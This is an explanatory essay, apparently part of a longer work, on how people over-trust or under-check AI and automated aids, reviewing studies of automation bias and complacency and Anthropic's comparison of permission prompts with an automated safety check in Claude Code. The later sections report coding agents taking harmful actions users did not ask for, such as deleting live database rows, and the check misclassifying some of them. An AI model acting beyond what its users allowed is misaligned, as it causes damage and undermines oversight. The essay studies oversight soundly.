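In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment, and point to how widely people already use algorithms to choose routes, films and romantic partners. This can be reconciled with algorithm aversion, because people can prefer algorithms in general and still turn against one whose mistakes they have seen. Dzindolet's students also expected far fewer errors from a machine than from a person, and most of Dietvorst's participants chose the model when they knew nothing about its record.

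Experts can also be more likely than others to disregard algorithms. Wolczynski and colleagues recount that professional forecasters in Logg's research valued algorithms less than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate. They describe a similar pattern in medicine, where experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, particularly when it contradicted their first diagnosis, and those who dismissed the advice were more likely to misdiagnose. In another study they cite, radiologists in two of three departments found engaging with AI tools so burdensome that they stopped considering the tools' results.

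Skilled workers can also have good reason to ignore AI. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. The company randomly gave some of its customer-service staff an AI assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and suggested solutions. Staff could use, change or ignore each suggestion. On average, those with the assistant worked faster and received better customer ratings, but customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days.

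The average results combine opposite effects on weaker and stronger staff. Staff whose ratings had been low before the experiment gained the most. Among the top fifth, using the assistant led to lower ratings and more customers coming back. These employees handled several chats at once, and when they used the assistant they spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly in its later stages. The researchers suspect that the assistant disrupted the way they worked. Weaker employees who ignored it probably missed out on faster work and better ratings, while top performers who ignored it may have served customers better. The experiment measured the overall effect of using the assistant, so it does not show the effect of ignoring a correct suggestion, which could still have interrupted someone who already knew the answer.

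The main drawback of using coding agents is often the time it takes to review their work. Suppose a developer needs 60 minutes to fix a bug by hand. Giving the bug to an agent takes 5 minutes, the agent is right 80% of the time, and a full review always reveals whether the fix works. If it doesn't, the developer starts again by hand. Using the agent then takes an average of 17 minutes (5 minutes plus 20% of 60 minutes) plus the review time, so it saves time on average only if the review takes less than 43 minutes.

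If reviewing takes 50 minutes, this developer is right to avoid the agent, even if its 80% success rate impresses them. Raising that rate to 90% would save six minutes per bug, but using the agent would still be slower than working by hand. Cutting the review to 20 minutes would save 30 minutes and make the agent worth using. Anthropic has observed that its users grant its models less autonomy than the models can handle, and long review times may justify some of that caution.

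## How users come to accept wrong output

Users who keep using an agent still have to decide which of its results to accept. Some can inspect the work for mistakes, but others have to judge it by signs that usually accompany good work, such as fluent writing, a confident tone, citations, a finished look or a passed test. These users may also assume that an agent that succeeded at one task will succeed at another.

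### Judging by the finish

Language models produce most of these signs whether or not their output is correct. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that users come to confuse "stylistic polish with epistemic reliability", because models present invented facts in the same assured language as true ones. Long output is also harder to read carefully. Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024) describe in *Ironies of Generative AI* a study in which programmers faced with many code suggestions scanned them for familiar keywords and structures. A programmer who scans this way could accept a repair to the invoice code that has all the expected keywords but still sends two invoices.

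Judging people's work by how finished it looks is often sensible, because people usually find it hard to produce a finished-looking solution to a problem they haven't solved. Suppose a colleague and an agent each get 75% of their bug fixes right. The colleague's fixes look finished 95% of the time when they are right and 40% of the time when they are wrong. For the agent, the figures are 98% and 94%. If a fix looks finished, the chance that it is right rises from 75% to 88% for the colleague, but only to 76% for the agent. A developer who learned to review code by reading colleagues' work will therefore trust the agent's finished-looking fixes too much.

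Citations are a better sign that an answer is correct than tidiness is, but they can also mislead people. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. They first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported the AI's answer, and could change theirs. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

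The citations helped indicate whether the AI was right. On questions that three physicians had rated, its answers were correct 92.9% of the time when at least two of them thought at least one source supported the answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. The physicians were guided by the citations, which helped them when the AI was right and harmed them when it was wrong.

| Situation | No source seemed to support the AI | At least one source seemed to support the AI |
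|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The bottom row contains only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not control which sources seemed supportive. A physician who already found the AI's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously, despite instructions to judge the two separately. Still, the pattern fits people treating supportive sources as a good but imperfect sign that an answer is correct. Relying on that sign helped overall, but it also led many of them to give up a correct answer.

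### Wrong alerts and missing alerts

Systems that give alerts as well as answers can lead people into two kinds of error. A *commission error* is following a wrong instruction or recommendation, as when a developer merges an agent's faulty fix. An *omission error* is failing to act on a problem because the system didn't report it, as when a developer overlooks a security flaw because the reviewing agent didn't flag it.

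In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people with and without an automated aid in a simulated flight task. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed results from what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Over eight flights, 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, required attention. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid missed six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. Students with the aid knew that it could err and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

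| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid overlooked 41% of the events it missed, compared with 3% of the same events for students without it. The report's discussion puts accuracy with the aid at 65% on these events, but its averages imply 59%. Students also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although a glance at the gauges or map would have shown they were wrong. The "about 6" in the table comes from subtracting the other results from the total.

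Across all 100 events in the 1999 paper, the students with the aid did better than those without it. They got about 11 more of the ordinary events right and about six fewer of the 12 on which the aid failed. The paper's abstract stresses that people without the aid did better, which is true only of those 12 events. The aid was therefore worth having unless an error on one of the 12 was more than about 1.8 times as harmful as an error on an ordinary event, which it might well be in a cockpit.

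### Physicians given wrong advice

Trained professionals might resist wrong advice better than the students, who were working on an unfamiliar task. A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians, chosen at random, received the original recommendations, and the other half received a version with errors planted in three of the six cases. About 70% of physicians in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician.

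| Measure | Original advice (22 physicians) | Errors in three of six cases (22 physicians) | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages include three cases in which both groups got sound advice. If the planted errors did not affect diagnoses in those cases, they lowered the share of correct leading diagnoses by about 37 percentage points in the other three. That is a large effect for physicians recently trained in the problem. However, the trial did not compare trained with untrained physicians, so the course may have prevented some errors.

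Every physician in the trial had access to ChatGPT, so the trial also can't show whether wrong advice is worse than none. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) made that comparison for cases on which an AI was inaccurate. Clinicians diagnosed 63% of these cases correctly on their own and 53% with the AI's predictions. When the AI withheld predictions it was likely to get wrong, clinicians were right 62% of the time. But withholding predictions also increased false negatives, in which clinicians miss a condition the patient has. Some may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, much as the students did when no alert appeared.

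Experience offers some protection against accepting wrong output. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

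These experiments contain many more errors than a good system would make. People can be quite bad at rejecting wrong advice and still do better with an AI that is seldom wrong. If wrong advice lowers the share of correct diagnoses by 37 percentage points, as the Pakistani trial suggests, an AI that is wrong in one case in 20 would lower the average by about two points compared with one that is never wrong. Its correct advice could easily make up for that. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 9.1% of 5,264 readings by pathologists changed from wrong to right with the AI's help, while only 0.6% lost accuracy.

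### A hiring test with an agent

The physicians each had a short case and a recommendation to compare with their own judgment, but an agent's user may get an entire piece of work at once, in a field they don't know. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed this situation among 20 professionals at a large technology company. Five were data scientists, and the rest were designers, product managers and software engineers. Each had 30 minutes to complete a data-science assignment from the company's hiring process, using GitHub Copilot as an agent. Job applicants had been given several days to complete it without AI.

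Participants had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The instructions pointed out that the data did not include who had left, so participants needed a reasonable substitute. Without guidance, the agent made a circular one. For example, it might label people with few meetings as leavers and then train a model to predict that label from the number of meetings. Such a model can be more than 90% accurate because it only has to reproduce the agent's own rule, but it has learned nothing about who leaves. Data scientists call this problem *label leakage*. The high accuracy score reassured anyone who did not ask what it measured.

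Fifteen participants ended up with a trained model, and 11 of the models had this flaw. None of those 11 people noticed, including the four whom the researchers classed as experts based on their experience and self-rated skill.

Participants who handed over more of the work finished more of it. The table groups them by how they began and gives their average scores for completeness and validity.

| How participants began | People | Share who were experts | Completeness | Validity |
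|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted the assignment into the agent | 9 | 33% | 82% | 51% |
| Asked the agent questions | 6 | 17% | 38% | 50% |
| Explored the data and divided up the task | 5 | 80% | 18% | 65% |

Experts more often held back, and only two of the eight produced a complete working analysis with example results, compared with six of the 12 novices. But experts scored 51% on questions about what they had built, while novices scored 22%. One expert, a data scientist, answered every question correctly with a notebook that was 12.5% complete. Expertise did not help another, who gave the whole job to three subagents, ran out of time before reading the result, and could not answer any of the questions.

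At the other extreme, a designer sent the agent only the assignment and one follow-up message asking whether the prototype met all the listed requirements. The notebook scored 100% for completeness, but the designer could not explain how the model worked. The agent's check of its own work had confirmed that every part was present without establishing whether the parts were right.

Ma and colleagues conclude that people who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence about completeness. Validity differs by 14 points between the first and last rows of the table, which cover groups of nine and five people. Participants who understood their work well scored 62% for validity and the others 51%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Unfinished work could also fail on fewer items, because someone who never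 trained a model could not make it circular and was not scored on that item.

The study had twenty participants, which is enough to show how an error gets past someone. The researchers watched participants paste in the assignment, skim the result and accept a circular model, and found that experts did it too. The sample is too small to show how common this is. Even if these were typical professionals, 11 flawed models out of 15 would be compatible with a true rate from about 48% to 89%, and the researchers had chosen an assignment on which the agent was known to fail. Participants also decided how much to delegate, so those who delegated most may have been those who would have struggled anyway. The time limit probably encouraged delegation as well.

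Participants then reviewed a flawed analysis without AI and still missed mistakes, which suggests that agents were only part of the problem. When a mistake was visible in the text, such as leaving out everyone who did not use a certain tool, more than half of them usually caught it. But nobody noticed that the text described correlations of almost zero as meaningful negative ones. Readers had to compare the claim with the numbers to catch that, and nothing in the text suggested they needed to.

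### Giving an agent the wrong task

Misuse can also begin before there is any output, when someone gives an agent a task it can't do well. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that general-purpose models create an illusion of competence at everything, which hides their weaknesses in particular fields. Users can request a holiday plan or a contract through the same text box, so the interface doesn't show them which tasks the model does poorly.

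Marketing may add to the illusion. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, the study that identified five barriers to using agents well, first examined how companies advertise 102 products as agents. The advertised uses fell into three groups: operating other software, creating things such as slides, and doing research or giving advice. The researchers then asked 31 people to try one task from each of two groups, using OpenAI's Operator or Manus, another general-purpose agent. The tasks were planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. Most participants often used chatbots, but none had used this kind of agent.

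Participants were generally impressed and usually completed their tasks, but their expectations often did not match what the agents could do. Experience with chatbots may have encouraged some of these mistaken expectations. A chatbot can suggest a flight without opening an airline's website, so its success is weak evidence that an agent can get through the menus, logins and payment forms needed to book one.

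The study is less direct evidence that people give agents unsuitable work, because the researchers picked the tasks themselves and kept them simple enough to finish in 20 minutes. It shows that new users misjudge what agents can do, but not how often this leads them to delegate the wrong things at work. The agents' successes could even encourage unsuitable delegation, since someone who has watched an agent produce a decent itinerary may give it a harder job next.

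Some participants also treated an agent's failures as technical problems. Users who blame a glitch will try again, but they will do the task another way if they realise the agent can't do it. When an agent stops in the middle of a booking, the screen may look the same whether the cause is a glitch or a limit on what the agent can do.

### Does distrust help?

People can accept wrong output even from a system they underrate. In the flight experiment, students with the aid thought, on average, that about 82% of its instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%, but they still followed most of the wrong ones. Underrating the aid in general was not enough to make them check a particular instruction.

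Distrust may have offered some protection. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them, with a correlation of −0.44. (One sentence in the report states the opposite, but the table of correlations is clear.) However, the students gave these estimates after the flights, so checking the gauges may have caused the distrust by revealing more of the aid's errors. Students who felt more strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task tended to follow more wrong instructions, and this correlation was stronger, at 0.66.

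Ma and colleagues avoided that difficulty by measuring trust before the work began. Participants who trusted AI more were more confident in what they produced (a correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied with the agent. Trust had no detectable relationship with how complete or valid their work was. But only 17 notebooks were scored for validity, so a correlation had to be nearly 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance, and the study could have missed a moderate benefit of distrust.

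Distrust may not help users who cannot find the problems in an agent's output. One designer had the lowest trust in the study and little experience of data science, and said, "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to." The designer read the agent's output but admitted being unable to find problems in it. The notebook was 63% complete and scored 38% for validity, well below average.

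The students in the flight simulator could check a gauge when they had doubts, but the designer had no way to check the work and could only accept it or hand in nothing. Distrust probably protects people when they can check the output independently or do the task themselves. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, similarly reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Opacity can therefore increase misuse even among users who are uneasy about the agent.

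People may also misjudge how much they defer to agents. Ma and colleagues asked participants before the session how involved they usually were when working with agents, and later rated how involved they had been in the session. Seven of the 12 novices had claimed more involvement than the researchers observed, and none had claimed less. The unfamiliar assignment may explain some of the gap, since the question was about their usual work.

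### Making people think first

Telling people to be careful has not worked well. In a second flight experiment, Skitka had 144 students work alone or in pairs with an aid that again made six errors of each kind. Skitka told some students that they *could* verify the aid's instructions, told others that they *must*, and taught a third group about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction.

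Learning about the errors reduced the average number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59. The order to verify, the on-screen reminder and the presence of a second crew member had no detectable effect. None of the four measures reduced omission errors. A likely reason is that people have no cue to check when the system misses an event, as they do when it gives a wrong instruction.

In a simulator study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that trying to make professional pilots feel accountable had no significant effect on their performance, although pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Pilots also remembered seeing evidence that had never appeared, so people's later accounts of whether they checked may be unreliable.

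Another approach, which psychologists call *cognitive forcing*, is to make people think about the problem before they can accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. Some worked alone. Others immediately saw a simulated AI's suggestion with an explanation, and some of them were also told when the AI was unsure. The remaining three groups had to ask for the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

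People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with the three forcing designs than when they saw the explanation straight away, but they still followed some on meals they would have judged better alone. The designs that reduced over-reliance most also got the worst ratings. People found them harder to use, and liked and trusted them less. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need it least.

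Later experiments tried to get the same benefit with fewer drawbacks. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies, with 264 and 210 people, in which participants looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected mistakes in a text. They relied less on wrong suggestions when they were given only part of the explanation. The method works only if people can fill in the missing part themselves, so it would be harder to apply to an agent whose users already see too little.

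*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of asking people questions about an AI's plan, which is closer to how people use agents. The 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews. Three of the plans contained an error that carried over into the draft. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second had to choose the most important step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

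Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance most and did not make the work feel more demanding. Asking both questions was no better. Participants thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, so their preference was again a poor guide to what worked. In the invoice example, asking what the agent had assumed could lead a developer to its theory about double clicks, but the developer would still need to know about automatic renewals to reject it.

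Questions about a plan also suit agents because they interrupt the user only a few times. A 30-second pause before each of 300 actions would add two and a half hours to a task, and a developer would soon turn the pauses off. But reviewing a plan doesn't reveal mistakes the agent makes while carrying it out, and Ghosh and colleagues left such mistakes out of their experiment.

Information about ChatGPT's reliability improved physicians' diagnostic reasoning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings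 from three models from different families. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the others, although the plausible range is wide, from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

The trial did not test the benchmark figure and the traffic light separately. The benchmark figure was the same for every case, so only the traffic light could help physicians identify the three wrong recommendations, and only if the other models did not make the same mistakes. Errors that researchers plant in one model's advice are unlikely to appear in the others' answers. But models may well make the same natural errors, and the light could then be green for a wrong diagnosis.

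## How checking declines when an agent usually succeeds

In both trials with physicians, three of the six cases contained planted errors, so anyone who checked ChatGPT's advice soon found a reason to keep checking. Users of a good agent find few such reasons. If 98% of its fixes are right, a developer who reviews five a day finds a bad one about once every two working weeks. The developer finds nothing wrong in the other 49 reviews and has other work to do.

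Much of the evidence for complacency comes from people who had several tasks to do at once and paid less attention to the one that seemed to be going well without them, which is different from the smugness the word suggests.

### Three tasks at once

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a PC for four half-hour sessions. They kept the aircraft on track and managed its fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some people, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

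After about 20 minutes, people with the steady routine were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose routine kept changing. But when monitoring the system was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. Reliable automation made people inattentive only when they also had something else to attend to.

The group whose automation had constant reliability included people whose automation was consistently poor, so the main comparison is between constant and changing reliability and does not isolate the effect of frequent success. A developer might also become inattentive to a consistently mediocre agent if its results stop being surprising.

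Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the later studies and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. In the flight simulation, people who stopped steering would see the aircraft drift at once, but they could stop watching the gauges without consequence until the routine missed a malfunction. Similarly, a developer with an agent running in the background can see unanswered messages pile up, but an unread log causes no trouble until the agent makes a mistake. Running several agents at once increases the competition for the developer's attention.

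This account also fits the mining-drill experiment by Zuniga and colleagues, in which students lost very little by looking at the hidden cart and kept looking.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and report that simple practice does not overcome it. Experience can help people recognise a wrong answer in front of them without making them more likely to look for one. This may explain why experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones, even though experts also become complacent. A skilled programmer who could recognise a dangerous command in a second may still approve it unread. Practice with a reliable agent may even make complacency worse, because the programmer mostly learns that checking finds nothing.

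### Looking without seeing

People can also keep checking but stop taking in what they see. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, the students had to identify the fault and order the right repair, while also recording the carbon dioxide level every minute and responding to a signal. Three groups of 14 had an aid that diagnosed each fault, and a fourth group worked without one.

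The researchers told students with the aid that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. To check a diagnosis, students clicked on readings such as tank levels and flow rates, each of which then appeared for ten seconds. This let the researchers record which readings every student had looked at.

The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and got the 19th wrong. Over the first 18, which took two hours, students opened 93.5% of the readings they needed to confirm the diagnoses, and this share did not fall. They opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, so they had found a quicker way to do the same check. Students skipped steps mainly where checking took the most work. To confirm the most complex faults, they had to change a setting and see how the system responded, and students with the most automated version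 of the aid tended to skip this.

Eighteen of the 42 students with an aid accepted its wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. Eleven of the 18 opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong, but spent no longer on each than usual. Students who caught the error slowed down when the numbers did not fit.

In a second experiment, with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation just after the aid's final, wrong diagnosis and asked what the students had seen. Eleven had accepted the diagnosis, five after opening all the readings needed to check it. Four of those five could not report the readings correctly. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the diagnosis, but the screen had shown a much lower flow. The numbers are small, but the pilots in the simulator study by Mosier and colleagues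 made a similar mistake when they remembered evidence that had never appeared.

These five students would look careful in a log that records only activity. Similarly, if a company requires a developer to approve every change an agent makes, its records will show who approved each change and when, but not whether anyone understood it.

### How little checking is too little?

Neville Moray, who ran the pasteurisation experiments with John Lee, objected to much of this research in a 2000 paper with Toshiyuki Inagaki. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they wrote that calling behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in the design of the system. They proposed comparing how often people check with how often they should, given the risk of an error and their other work. They called this best rate of checking "eutactic"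 and considered people complacent only if they checked less often than that.

People who check at the best rate will still miss things. Suppose an agent's warning stays on the screen for one minute, and a developer with other work to do is best off checking every ten minutes. A developer who follows this schedule exactly will see only about one warning in ten. A researcher who counted missed warnings might call that developer complacent.

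The best rate of checking can also fall as people learn that an agent rarely makes errors, because each check is then worth less. Suppose a developer thinks a new agent is equally likely to get 10% or 1% of its fixes wrong, for an expected error rate of 5.5%. After 20 correct fixes in a row, the chance that the agent has the 10% error rate drops from 50% to 13%, and the expected error rate drops to about 2.2%. Each check is now worth about 40% of what it was at the start. If checking takes much effort, this developer should do less of it. The reasoning fails if some of the 20 fixes contained errors that nobody noticed.

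Few studies meet Moray and Inagaki's test. The 1993 experiment measured how many failures people caught, which does not show whether they checked too seldom. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson later worked out the best strategy for a similar flight simulation and compared it with existing data on what people had done. The best strategy for that task did not depend on how reliable the automation was. People whose automation had constant, high reliability divided their attention less efficiently than the others, but they became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson therefore argue that complacency does not explain why these people monitored poorly overall.

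The life-support experiments come closer to meeting the test, because the researchers determined in advance which readings a full check of each diagnosis required. The 93.5% result falls slightly short of that standard. The standard was fair for students told to check every diagnosis, but it does not establish that a full check is worth the time. For a developer with forty changes to review and no such instructions, it would have to account for the time checking takes.

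The students who looked at the numbers without taking them in are a clearer case. They spent as much time as a full check takes and got none of the benefit. However serious or rare an error is, they would have done better either to read the numbers properly or to skip them.

### Practising on failures

People who check an aid less because it keeps succeeding might check it more if they see it fail during training. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this with 24 engineering students and an earlier version of the life-support simulation. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check the system. For half of them, the aid also failed to announce two of the ten faults during training. To make sure these students noticed both failures, the experimenter had them record every fault and gave them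 feedback on their records.

The main session contained 14 faults. The aid correctly announced and diagnosed the first nine, gave no alarm for the 10th or 13th, and misdiagnosed the 14th.

| | Heard that the aid could fail | Also met missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute when no alarm was on | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Students who overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
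| Students who overlooked the second | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings opened before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |

A warning in words did little to prepare students for the first missing alarm. After that, students without the special training did almost as well on the second as those who had it. They seem to have learned about as much from one failure in the main session as the others did from two in training, but in a real spacecraft that first failure could have had serious consequences.

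The training did not help students catch wrong diagnoses. About three-quarters of all students accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, with no real difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the training exposed students to wrong diagnoses instead of missing alarms. Those students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch more closely when there was no alarm. In both experiments, the trained students learned to distrust the function they had seen fail. Each group had about a dozen students, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference at the first missing alarm is too large to attribute to chance.

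The effect of an early failure can last for at least two hours. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, half of the students met a wrong diagnosis at the start of the main session. Two of these 44 students accepted the wrong diagnosis given at the end of the session, compared with nine of the other 44. Among students who worked for the full two hours, those who had met the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others.

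Their trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. They kept checking thoroughly after that, so measuring only trust would have missed the failure's lasting effect on their behavior.

The same experiment gives little support to the idea that checking keeps declining as successes accumulate. Among students who had not met an early failure, six of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and only three of 22 did after 20. The difference could easily be chance, but a steady decline in checking would have produced the opposite pattern. Any decline may have happened during training, when the aid was always right, or it may take months, as Manzey and colleagues suggest these effects usually do outside the laboratory.

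For coding agents, the results suggest that training has to include the kinds of failure developers need to catch. A company could slip harmless imitations of dangerous commands into an agent's requests for permission and tell developers when they had approved one. This would probably make developers better at noticing dangerous commands, but it would be less likely to help them notice that an agent investigating duplicate invoices had never opened the payment code. To train for that, the company would also have to plant omissions, which are harder to invent and to give feedback on.

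### One dangerous command

A recent experiment with a coding agent used a similar planted failure, but to measure people's checking rather than improve it. Claude Code originally asked for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026, Anthropic began to replace these prompts, for most individual and team subscribers, with an automated check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment, which the company ran to compare the prompts with the automated check.

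Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study, and they worked in a test environment. In each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran either way. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the automated check.

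Testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated check blocked 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of this table follows from that.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check missed, or about 5% (middle column). If they had reviewed everything the check allowed, the share of dangerous commands blocked would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

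Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check did equally well throughout. This resembles the pattern in the flight simulation, but each tester met only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Someone who clicks through prompts without reading them will reach the 50th sooner than someone who reads each one, and Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. Part of the drop could therefore be due to a larger share of careless testers among those who had seen many prompts, rather than to testers becoming less careful as they saw more.

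Even if the whole fall of 12 percentage points was a real decline, a run of safe prompts during the session cannot explain most of the testers' misses, because they already missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session. Some may have become used to approving prompts without reading them carefully in other work with agents, and others may never have read them carefully.

The testers also had little reason to read the commands carefully. The code was not theirs, and deleting everything in a test environment destroys nothing anyone wants. A developer asked to approve the same command on a company's customer database might read it much more carefully. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many dangerous commands developers miss on their own projects.

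Anthropic was also making a case for its product. It designed the comparison, chose the commands and published the result in its announcement of the change. An automated check is likely to do well on clearly dangerous commands, so a set of commands that were harder to judge might have narrowed the gap.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post, describes the check more cautiously. It reports a test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, for example by deleting something it judged to be in the way. The check missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the missed cases, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. The post describes switching to the check as "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review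 every action. The August announcement still recommends that people review changes to important production systems themselves.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and used an AI model to grade each one for harm. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated check. Users chose which mode to work in, so those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. Still, they approved actions that caused serious harm, so approval prompts fail on real projects as well as in the test environment.

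### Prompts and plans

According to the August announcement, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. The engineering post put the figure at 93% and called the problem "approval fatigue". But a high approval rate by itself is only weak evidence of careless checking, because most of the commands are routine. If 97% of them were fine, a user who judged every prompt correctly would also approve 97%.

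Reading every approval prompt may not be worth the time. Suppose a prompt takes five seconds to read, which costs about eight cents for a developer paid $60 an hour. If one command in 10,000 would do $500 of damage, skipping the prompt costs five cents on average, so the developer should skip it. If the damage were $50,000, skipping would cost $5 on average, and the developer should read every prompt. By Moray and Inagaki's test, approving commands without reading the prompts could be sensible in a folder of experiments but complacent in a company's payment system.

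Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before starting work, compared with about 3% of permission prompts. So they still pay some attention to the agent, and they seem to put their effort where it is more likely to change the result.

The comparison makes users' checking of permission prompts look a little worse than it is. Users who often reject plans may only want something done another way, and a user who asks to see a plan presumably intends to read it. But plans are also easier to review, because they arrive once, before the work starts, and describe it in words, whereas a developer may see dozens or hundreds of permission prompts in a day, each about a single command. If attention is limited, a developer will give more of it to a few plans than to a hundred prompts.

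### Approving less and interrupting more

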